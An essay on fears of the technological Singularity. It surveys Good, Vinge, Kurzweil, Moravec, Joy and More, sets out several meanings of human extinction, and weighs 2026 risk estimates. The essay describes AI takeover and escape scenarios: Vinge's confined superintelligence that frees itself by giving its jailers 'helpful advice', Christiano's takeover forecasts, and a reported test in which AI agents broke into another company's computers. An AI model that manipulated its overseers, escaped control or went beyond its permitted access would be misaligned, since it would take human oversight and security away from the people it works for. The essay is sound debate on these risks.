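# Should humans fear the Singularity as the end of humanity?

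## The Singularity and the people who argue about it

The technological Singularity is a supposed point at which machines smarter than humans speed up change so much that the human era as we know it ends or becomes unpredictable. Most people who write about it expect the cause to be superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Many of them are transhumanists, who hold that humans may and should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. They look forward to posthumans, beings with at least one general capacity, such as lifespan or intellect, far beyond what any present human can reach. Others accept much the same forecast and find it alarming. They may fear that the transition will go wrong and kill people, or that it will go as planned and leave nobody we would call human.

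### From Good's argument to Vinge's prediction

Most of the debate rests on a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

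Good did not mean this mainly as a warning. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century.

The argument has a gap. A machine that is better at design than its designers can build something better than they could, but this does not necessarily mean that it can build something much better than itself, or that each round brings as large a gain as the last. If every generation added half the improvement of the one before, the gains would run 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their total would never exceed twice the first. An explosion depends on how hard each further improvement is to find, which Good's definition does not cover.

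In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen: computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might wake up together with their users; people might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman themselves; or biologists might improve the natural human intellect. Having several possible routes made him more confident in his prediction, but the first three all depend on better computer hardware, so they are less independent than they appear.

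Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence with the arrival of humans to show why it would change the pace of events. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" questions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those simulations faster still would leave us about as far behind as we left the animals. He disagreed with Good about control, arguing that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

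Vinge also did not think we could confine a superhuman mind. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that would also set you free. Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity". A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as ours differs from a dog's, and no amount of extra speed would give a dog human insight. He argued that laws against the work would not help either, because every advance in automation brings such military and commercial advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

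He did describe how he might be wrong. The human brain might have far more computing power than most researchers assumed, or the critics of machine intelligence might be right in principle. In either case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful computers that never became conscious.

Vinge took the possibility of extinction seriously, but it was perhaps not the scariest outcome. Even in the best case, in which humans become their own successors and live indefinitely, he doubted that a mind that had grown for long enough would feel much kinship with its original self.

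### Three prospects

Vinge's phrase "end of the human era" covers several quite different fates, and a person might reasonably dread one and want another. Three of them come up repeatedly in this debate.

Transformation is change in existing people, through enhancement or merging with machines, to the point where they may no longer be human. The best-known account comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who built early reading machines for the blind. *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes robots the size of blood cells that travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. They might begin by providing virtual reality, replacing the signals from a person's senses. Later they would add connections between neurons, eventually multiplying the brain's hundred trillion by a million. The person would think faster and download knowledge instead of studying it. This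 would involve no surgery, and nobody would die. The worry is that the person would stop being human, or stop being herself, so gradually that nobody could say when it happened.

In mind uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, technicians scan a brain and run a working model of it on a computer. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a version in which the patient stays awake. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes a robot surgeon with a manipulator that branches repeatedly, ending in billions of fingers a few nanometres across. The fingers expose the brain and monitor the cells on its surface. Once the robot's computer has worked out what those cells do, it simulates their activity, and the surgeon removes them. Repeating this through the whole brain would leave an empty skull and a running program. The patient would either be in the computer or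 have died during the operation, while still talking. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec regards such operations as highly desirable because he is certain that superintelligent machines will overtake us and sees no other way to keep up.

Supersession is the replacement of humans, in control or in existence, by artificial beings that did not grow out of particular people. Moravec describes this too, in his later book *Robot*. After the Panama isthmus joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years, because the placentals had slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems. He argues that robot industries in a completely free market would do the same to us, without malice, by bidding against one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He allows that governments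 could tax the robots and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

### The early debate

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, expected machines to match human intelligence within forty years. He did not mean to frighten anyone, and his title presents the machines as our children. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, estimates that human genes hold about a billion bits of information, which blind selection took some three billion years to find. Selection then produced nervous systems that learn, and learning is a faster kind of evolution. But while our genes usually survive in our relatives, much of what we work hard to learn dies with us. If the learned part is what matters, then machines that carry it on are heirs of a sort, whatever they are made of. The writer Brad Leithauser, in *No Loyalty to DNA*, recognized how much this asks of us, observing that Moravec wants us to redraw the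 tree of life so that its main division separates the organic from the inorganic, rather than plants from animals.

Twelve years later Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the same forecasts with horror. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) dates his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Joy mainly argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the construction of materials and devices atom by atom) and robotics could do harm through accident or malice, because all three involve things that can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-copying device can become many. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large plants, whereas Joy expected that small groups or even individuals could misuse the newer technologies with knowledge alone. He thought defensive shields were either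 unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. This had precedents, since the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

Joy also had a different fear, which he did not always separate from this one. Even if everything worked and we downloaded ourselves into our machines, he doubted that we would still be ourselves, or human at all. He rejected Moravec's metaphor, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children". Arms control does not address this fear, because a treaty could prevent a plague and still allow the downloading.

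Some transhumanists did not share Joy's view that people can and should prevent the end of humanity. In a message in the mailing-list thread *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), M. E. Smith expected many of the list's readers to disagree with Joy for that reason.

The philosopher Max More, president of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, wrote the fullest answer from that side. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argues that relinquishment cannot work and would be wrong even if it could. Six billion people will not all give up technologies that promise medical benefits and military power, and governments have failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. A partial ban would leave these technologies to the people least likely to use them responsibly. More accepts voluntary restraint in particular cases, such as designing nanomachines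 that stop working without some rare ingredient. His moral argument is that delay also kills, because people die of ageing and disease every day, a "serial extinction" to which he thinks habit has made us indifferent.

More makes a strong case that a worldwide ban is not feasible, but a weaker one against Joy's precedents, which he does not discuss. The two men disagree about ethics as well as the odds of survival. More says that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it did improve our chances of survival, because he finds mere survival inadequate compared with the search for knowledge and the drive to exceed our limits. Someone who thinks that humanity's continued existence matters in itself will not accept a lower chance of survival in exchange for these goals, even if the technology also cures many diseases. More also complains that Joy relied only on Moravec for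 his view of AI and ignored Kurzweil's account, in which people gradually absorb the machines and there is no rival species.

### Wall, takeover or surge

By 2002 "Singularity" had come to mean several things. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange published that February, More distinguished three meanings: a "wall", a horizon beyond which we can say nothing useful about the future; an "AI-Singularity" on Moravec's model, in which self-improving machines leave humans behind and guarantee them no place; and a "surge", a historically brief but continuous passage from human to posthuman. He expected the surge, in which people may be at different stages at the same time and very long lives may well come before superintelligence. He was uneasy about the wall, and about Vinge's talk of all the old rules vanishing in the blink of an eye, because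 the idea sounded to him like a religious rapture. He already knew of longevity enthusiasts who did not exercise because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time.

Kurzweil replied with mathematics that he and Moravec had discussed by email in 1999, which bears on the gap in Good's argument. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a given sum buys. If W grows at a rate proportional to V (dW/dt = V, leaving out constants), and V is proportional to W, the result is a surge, with exponential growth that is very fast but finite at every date.

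Moravec objected that independent inventions multiply. An algorithm that halves the work, a chip layout that doubles the computation per gate and a circuit that doubles the number of gates together make a machine eight times as capable, not six. V then grows like e^W, and the equation dW/dt = e^W gives V = −1/t, which climbs slowly while t is large and negative and becomes infinite at t = 0. The two agreed that the first assumption was too pessimistic and the second too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. An intermediate assumption, V = W², still makes V infinite at a finite time, as does any power of W above one.

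No real machine computes infinitely fast, so the model fails where it predicts infinite speed, and Kurzweil assumed that growth would stop before that point. The model's result depends heavily on an exponent that nobody has measured well, which describes how strongly knowledge speeds up its own growth. A small change in that exponent can make the difference between rapid progress and runaway growth.

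Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 calculations per connection) and thought $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. He expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive at about 2045. More's best guess for the Singularity was near the middle of the century, but he would commit only to a range, no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100. He pointed out that electricity and the telephone took decades to change how people lived, and that businesses often fail to profit from good new software because they don't change their habits. Kurzweil replied that progress gets around such obstacles, as water flows around stones in a stream.

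Max More and Ray Kurzweil disagreed less about dates than about More's phrase "the remaining human future". Kurzweil disliked it because it suggested that something profound would be lost. He wanted to call the period after the Singularity post-biological rather than post-human, because he thought the new intelligence would derive from ours and could keep our better values. Much of the later dispute about fear depends on whether this is a discovery about the future or just a broad use of the word "human".

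Four months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, attacked Kurzweil on different grounds in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*. Yudkowsky wanted people to work on making the Singularity go well, and he complained that Kurzweil only predicts it. Kurzweil wins his argument when the audience believes that the Singularity will happen, so he sees any claim that people could improve the outcome as a weakness, since it implies that things might go badly if they don't act.

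Yudkowsky also had a technical objection. A few days earlier, in the online *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), he had asked how superintelligent AI could arrive in 2029 and yet not "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Kurzweil replied that a machine able to pass for human would not transform history at once, and that further growth, more such machines and the maturing of other technologies would take a bit longer. Yudkowsky found this bizarre. If minds much faster than ours do the research, a curve that describes human research gives no reason to expect the old pace to continue. Good's argument was the same, and Kurzweil's own equations support the same conclusion under slightly different assumptions.

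The charge of passivity is partly unfair. Kurzweil had told More that technology could go wrong with "profoundly disturbing consequences", and that we should strive to keep human values beyond the Singularity. Still, the same chat partly supports Yudkowsky. He asked both guests what they would tell the first team to build a self-improving AI. Vinge said that arms races against the clock were the most likely way to a hellish disaster. Kurzweil first doubted that there would be such a clear threshold, then offered the advice "Respect your elders".

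### How near it looks in 2026

Three of the early predicted dates are now close. Moravec's forty years end in 2028, Kurzweil expects a human-level machine in 2029, and Vinge's window closes in 2030. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity itself and More's best guess are still about two decades away. In the autumn of 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the essayist Scott Alexander exchanged open letters on whether it is sensible to expect superintelligence at all. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies by pointing to the progress of OpenAI's GPT models. Early ones could not add one trophy to two, later ones could, and by his account an unreleased model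 just beyond GPT-6 has recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He also cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across very different tests.

Alexander has the better argument about whether "more intelligent" means anything when comparing GPT-6 with GPT-2. He concedes that progress will level off eventually and says only that nobody has a good reason to place the ceiling just below the human level. That is fair, but we can't infer from the lack of a known ceiling when machines will pass that level. His case also doesn't depend on Good's loop. He expects the process that produced GPT-6 to produce GPT-7, 8 and 9, whereas an intelligence explosion would require AI systems to take over much of AI research and speed it up with each generation. Solving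 a hard mathematics problem is some evidence of research ability, but proofs don't require a laboratory or months of training runs. Pinker's remark about experiments is therefore a stronger objection to an intelligence explosion than to superintelligence as such, because even a very clever researcher may have to wait for results. Someone could expect machines to pass the human level within a few years and still be quite unsure whether Vinge's runaway would follow in weeks, in decades or not at all.

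## What would count as the end of humans

People who disagree about when machines will overtake us can still agree that human extinction would be terrible. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The philosopher Émile Torres replied in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023) that some of the signatories use "extinction" in a different sense than most readers assume.

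"The end of humans" can refer to at least five things:

- every living person dies;
- the species *Homo sapiens* disappears, whether or not anyone dies early;
- our line of descent ends and leaves no successor;
- people or their descendants go on living but lose whatever makes a life human;
- humans survive but lose control over the future.

Some of these can happen without the others.

### How a species ends

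The death of everyone is the clearest case, but people disagree about what makes it so bad. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time, even if humanity does not go extinct. The difference seems to be that others will survive them. A plague that killed everybody in a month would also take decades of life from its victims. But if we are troubled mainly because nobody comes afterwards, then a decline in which nobody is killed and people stop having children should trouble us nearly as much.

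Biologists call a species extinct when its last member dies, and functionally extinct once the surviving members can no longer reproduce and recover. If humans became unable to have children, they would be functionally extinct decades before the last person died. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the two events because whether one leads to the other depends on assumptions about biology and technology. For instance, a population with working artificial wombs and stored embryos might still recover. Conservationists also use "extinction" in other ways, and researchers who sorted these uses into types found that each has its own role in campaigning (*Six different ways to think about 'extinction'*, The Conversation).

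A species can also disappear without its line dying out. If a whole population changes so much over many generations that taxonomists give its later members a new name, the old species no longer exists, but its descendants do. Biologists call this pseudoextinction. A common example is *Hyracotherium*, a dog-sized early relative of the horse. If modern horses descend from it, it is only pseudoextinct, but palaeontologists often cannot tell whether a fossil animal was an ancestor or a relative of one. Each generation in such a line is too similar to its parents to count as a new species, so taxonomists have to choose where to draw the boundary.

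Pseudoextinction requires the whole population to change. If only part of it changes, the species branches, and the older form may live on beside the newer one or may later die out. Dying out would be ordinary extinction, with a last member, even though a close relative survives. If some people enhanced themselves and the rest dwindled away, the rest would have gone extinct in this ordinary way, though talk of humanity "evolving into" something better suggests pseudoextinction, in which nobody is left behind.

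Biology is also a poor guide to who counts as posthuman. Someone who stayed healthy for five hundred years would be posthuman, because no human today can live nearly that long, but she would still belong to *Homo sapiens* if she could have children with ordinary people. A small genetic change that prevented interbreeding might produce a new species whose members thought and lived much as we do.

### Terminal, final and normative extinction

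Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction that matter for the debate about AI. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens when it dies out forever and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens when we have successors, but they lack something we think successors ought to have.

If genetic engineering produced a new species of posthumans within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* then died out, that would be terminal extinction but not final extinction. The same would be true if computer scientists built a population of intelligent machines and humans dwindled until none were left. To explain normative extinction, Torres imagines a world exactly like ours in which people hold down jobs, write poetry and support their favourite teams, but have no conscious experiences. Many people think that nothing in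 such a world would have any value, so they would regard machine heirs without consciousness as no better than having no heirs.

In a well-known thought experiment about accidental extinction, somebody tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone because our bodies contain useful atoms. Torres classes this as terminal but not final extinction, because the AI would remain as our successor, a term that covers anything that comes after us. It would also be normative extinction, since nobody hoped to leave behind a universe of paperclips.

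If successors are defined this broadly, AI could hardly ever cause final extinction, because it would have to destroy itself along with us. Whether AI would bring about the end of humans therefore depends almost entirely on normative extinction, and people disagree about what our successors ought to have. Consciousness is the most popular requirement, and some add a moral status like ours. But someone who thinks our successors ought to have human bodies, or at least remember us, could describe most posthuman futures as normative extinction too.

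Torres uses the taxonomy to criticize overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call "TESCREAL". According to Torres, people in these movements want to avoid final and normative extinction but do not ultimately mind terminal extinction. They could therefore sign a statement against "extinction" while accepting, or even hoping for, a future without *Homo sapiens*. This is a reasonable warning about the word, but it matters less for the 2023 statement, because people can sincerely oppose an AI that kills everybody whether or not they want posthuman successors.

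### Successors or altered selves

In the autumn of 2026 journalists began to write about "AI successionists". Sigal Samuel of *Vox* defined them as people who think that AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a second group, whose members do not want machines built from scratch to displace us. They want existing people to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds, but *Homo sapiens* might disappear either way.

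Torres divides the programme into two steps: creating or becoming a posthuman species, and then letting that species replace humanity. Replacement views accept both steps. The coexistence view accepts only the first, and holds that posthumans may arise while unmodified humans go on living beside them. Torres thinks this is implausible, because posthumans would have no use for us and better uses for the resources we consume. A person can want coexistence without accepting that prediction.

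Torres's examples support the first step better than the second. Altman has argued that we can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitized. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits but carry risks. Neither statement implies that unmodified people should die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public. Torres infers it from what would probably happen if posthumans ran the world. If the inference is right, it is a good reason to oppose what these men hope for. It is weaker evidence that they want this outcome, since people often support things without foreseeing the bad consequences.

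Elon Musk posted on 5 October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. They may be right, but a bootloader normally stays on the disk after it has run. Musk described a purpose for humans in the post but didn't say what would happen to them afterwards.

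### Bostrom's definition and its critics

Most of this debate uses a definition of existential risk that does not mention *Homo sapiens*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2013 as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development.

Suppose everybody gradually becomes posthuman and the posthumans lead excellent lives. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe would have occurred, because Earth-originating intelligent life would survive with its potential intact. Bostrom accepts this. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes in *'Humanity'*, he says there is no reason to think that the biological idea of a species matches what we have reason to value. If we changed so much that we no longer belonged to the species,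 this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and it might be very desirable, depending on what we turned into.

The definition can also count a future as a catastrophe even if *Homo sapiens* survives. Bostrom gives the example of a small population that ekes out a miserable existence. Torres quotes a more controversial claim of his, that permanently ruling out any transformative change in human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. Scott Alexander seems to hold a similar view. Torres quotes his recent letter to Steven Pinker, in which he says that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

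The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar position in *The Precipice* (2020). Finneron-Burns reports that Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. He cares about humans partly because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he writes that keeping humanity forever as it is now might squander most of its potential. His test differs a little from Bostrom's in how it excludes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine might count as Earth-originating intelligence, so Bostrom has to exclude it because its future is not desirable. Ord can deny that it belongs to humanity because it does not respond to moral reasons.

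Finneron-Burns objects that these thinkers all seem to care about what humans have or can do, not about humans themselves. If a machine could do the same, they would not regard the loss of *Homo sapiens* as a problem. She thinks that writers on extinction often build their reasons for valuing humanity into the meaning of the word. If so, the definition settles in advance whether a good posthuman world would still involve a terrible loss, which people disagree about. Anyone who adopts Bostrom's terms seems to have already answered that it would not.

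This objection is partly unfair to Bostrom, who gives a reason for leaving the species out of his definition. The definition also contains the word "desirable", so someone who thinks that no future without humans is desirable can accept it and conclude that even a happy posthuman world is an existential catastrophe. But few people who read that AI poses an "existential risk" will know this. They will assume the phrase refers to them and their children, so the objection is strongest when the phrase appears in public appeals.

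Finneron-Burns proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She arrives at this by considering cases in which people survive but something seems to have ended. A catastrophe might leave one man and one woman who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. A virus might remove everyone's ability to reason. Every human might live a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. She holds that humanity is over in all of these cases, and also if uploads or AIs replace us, however well they live. She borrows a further case from the philosopher Johann Frick, who imagines generations of people with normal bodies and brains who don't know that earlier generations existed.

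These cases show that people want more than the survival of a species, but her definition has odd results. If a worldwide tyranny made everyone wretched and then fell, we would have to say that humanity had gone extinct and come back. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived but, during the tyranny, lost much of what made its survival worth having. Her definition also requires human bodies, which settles the disputed question at the start, in the opposite direction from Bostrom. Her reason is that it may matter *to us* that humans are the ones who do these things, even if it would not matter from the point of view of the universe.

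Mogensen suggests a way to avoid searching for a correct definition. He imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds, derived from brain scans made in the distant past, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many people would value this very differently from ordinary extinction. He argues that whether the emulations count as human should depend on why we care about human survival. If we want to conserve something valuable that already exists, the emulations count because they resemble us, but radically alien descendants would not. If we care more about which values govern the future, our descendants can become as strange as they like, provided that they change for the right reasons. Mogensen adds that we are less likely to face such hard cases when we consider extinction in the near future, such as from a nuclear war next year. But if Kurzweil is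 right that the Singularity will come in 2045, hard cases could arise soon.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focus on extinction because it is more concrete than "catastrophe" and easier to agree about. They deliberately leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations of human minds remained, because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most current safety work. They are probably right about work on stopping an AI from killing everyone, but their argument for taking the danger seriously may depend on the answer more than they suggest. They reason that humans could not survive most possible future states of the Earth, so a powerful AI that nobody has made safe will probably bring about one of those. Emulations would need power and working computers, but not air, food or mild weather, so if they count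 as humanity, it could survive in more of the possible states.

### Alive but not in charge

Humans could also lose control of the future without losing anything else on the list. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilization. They consider humanity disempowered when it permanently loses meaningful influence over where civilization is going and has no realistic way to regain it. People might still be alive and prosperous. Delegating decisions to machines does not by itself count as disempowerment, because humans may keep the right to overrule or replace the machines. The loss might happen gradually, as institutions grow so dependent on AI that humans can no longer practically use that right.

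Some people propose making such a handover deliberately. Torres describes "AI 2040", a scenario whose co-authors include the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, as one in which people willingly give all power to trustworthy and virtuous AIs. This would kill no one and leave *Homo sapiens* intact, but it would end the "human era" in a fairly literal sense. It is less clear how much individuals would lose, because most people already have almost no influence over the direction of civilization. For them, the difference would be that the beings who do have that influence would no longer be human.

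### Five futures compared

The table below applies the five meanings to five futures. In the first, everyone chooses enhancement and passes the changes on to their children, until their descendants could no longer interbreed with people like us. In the second, everyone uploads their mind and no biological humans remain. In the third, people stop having children and die of old age, well cared for by friendly AIs that carry on afterwards. In the fourth, an AI indifferent to us kills everyone for resources. In the fifth, AIs keep humans healthy and free to have families, but permanently make all the major decisions.

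| Future | Does it kill everyone? | Does *Homo sapiens* disappear? | Do we leave no successor? | Does life stop being human? | Do humans lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary enhancement of all | No | Yes, by pseudoextinction | No, posthumans descend from us | Depends on what people change | Not if the enhanced stay in charge |
| Universal uploading | Disputed | Yes | No, emulations remain | Depends on how the emulations live | Depends on who runs the computers |
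| Childless decline amid friendly AIs | No, people die at the usual age | Yes | No, the AIs remain | Not until the last person dies | Yes, by the last death at the latest |
| Killing by an indifferent AI | Yes | Yes | No, the AI remains | Yes, human life ends | Yes |
| Humans kept safe without power | No | No | No, humans remain | Disputed | Yes |

The answers about successors are all "no" because the table uses Torres's definition, which counts anything that comes after us as a successor. If a successor has to develop from particular people, the answer becomes "yes" for the childless decline and for the killing. Those two futures would then differ mainly in whether anyone dies early. That difference is enormous for the people alive at the time, but someone who cares only about the species or its line of descent has little reason to prefer one future to the other. Uploading is hard to classify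 because, if an upload is not the same person as the original, universal uploading also kills everyone, though with their consent.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe matches none of these columns. Under it, the enhancement, the uploading and even the childless decline would not be existential catastrophes if what followed went well enough. Taken literally, the definition would also exclude the killing if the AI went on to build a splendid civilization. Bostrom could still call the killing a moral horror, but most people would find it strange to say it was not an existential catastrophe.

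Researchers and commentators often state a single probability of "doom" from AI. Two people who expect the same things to happen might say 5% and 50%, because the first counts only AI killing everyone and the second also counts a permanent loss of control. They would probably want different precautions. AI that reliably did what people asked would prevent the killing, but people could still ask it to enhance them, upload them or take over the government.

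## When fear of the Singularity is rational

Someone who calls it irrational to fear these futures may mean that they pose no danger, that fear does no good, or that the danger is worth facing. Suppose a patient is afraid of dying during heart surgery. If one in ten patients dies in that operation, her fear fits the facts. It may still do her no good, for instance if it keeps her awake the night before. And she may be right to have the surgery anyway, because without it the disease will kill her within months.

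The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warn against judging whether an emotion fits its object by whether it is right to feel it. A joke can be funny even when it would be cruel to laugh. Similarly, if AI were about to kill everyone, panic would fit the danger even though it might do a lot of harm.

Fear is fitting when its object really is dangerous to something the person has reason to care about. Harm must be a real possibility but not a certainty, because an inevitable loss calls for grief more than fear. People can also reasonably fear for their children or their country, not just themselves. The fear should be roughly in proportion to how bad and how likely the harm is.

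Popular lists of reasons to fear the Singularity often mix dangers with feelings. *Top 10 Reasons We Should Fear The Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists extinction first, the loss of our humanity through merging with machines sixth, and "fear of change" tenth. Extinction would clearly be a danger, and losing our humanity might be. But fear of change is itself a fear, so it can't be a reason to think the change is dangerous.

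Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible if the transition failed and killed people, but they disagree about how likely that is. If the transition succeeds and leaves nobody we would call human, people disagree mainly about whether anyone has lost something they had reason to keep.

### The chance of a fatal transition

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he began a series of three public lectures in Toronto by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the American president, would be as helpless as one person facing the US military.

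If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, Christiano would put the chance of an AI takeover at about even. He expects them to be more careful and hopes the real chance is much lower, but he still calls it exceptionally high. He has no quantitative model and says that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. He does not equate takeover with extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. Even if nobody died, he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination.

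Two months earlier, in September, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control lower, at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and takes this to mean more than 10%. But Christiano seems to be comparing orders of magnitude, so he could mean a figure below 10%. Even his earlier 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio, since it is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

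Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for this to be true, each listener's chance of being killed by AI would have to be at least one in five. His September figures do not imply a risk that high, because they cover only three years and include takeovers that people survive. He must expect much of the danger to come later, as he says elsewhere in the lecture.

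Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance that everyone dies within the next decade above 10%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. He argues that engineers make such systems by adjusting trillions of numbers until the machine behaves well, so when it does something nobody intended, there is no faulty line of code they can find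 and fix. His claim depends on somebody building such a machine and sets no date, so it doesn't directly conflict with a much lower estimate for the next ten years.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026). In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. El Destape's *Está delirando* explains that LeCun blames the people who ran the test for not isolating the agents properly, and thinks the agents did what their designers had built them to do. Christiano regards the incident as close to a rehearsal for a takeover, in which the agents mainly lacked the ambition to take over and a view of humans as obstacles.

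LeCun may be right that human carelessness caused the accident, but that is reassuring only if people will stop being careless or if careless people will never handle more dangerous systems. This incident alone does not justify zero concern.

The economist Robin Hanson gave a more general reason for optimism. In an older Overcoming Bias post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he recalls telling Yudkowsky that almost all innovation in history has been small, incremental and spread across many places. This makes it unlikely that one obscure AI would improve itself over a weekend and take over the world. It is a good objection to that scenario, but Christiano has a different worry, that the leading companies will automate their own research. He told his audience that he now thinks a sustained acceleration is about two-thirds likely, up from half two months earlier, although he has little confidence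 in the data.

Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that people need not worry about AI wiping out humanity by 2030, although he thinks it already does real harm. Someone who agrees with him about 2030 could still fear extinction at a later date, such as 2040.

A different objection is that all these figures are guesses. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says a percentage only makes a guess look like mathematics. It also warns against dismissing the fears completely, which is sensible, because a risk nobody can measure might be large.

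Fear could be fitting even if the chance were far below Hubinger's estimate. A healthy woman in her early twenties in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any one year, or 0.7% over ten years if the rate stays the same. If AI had even a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade, it would be more dangerous to her than everything else combined. A critic who doubts the 10% figure would still need good grounds for one well below 1% to show that her fear is unfitting.

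### Epicurus on being dead

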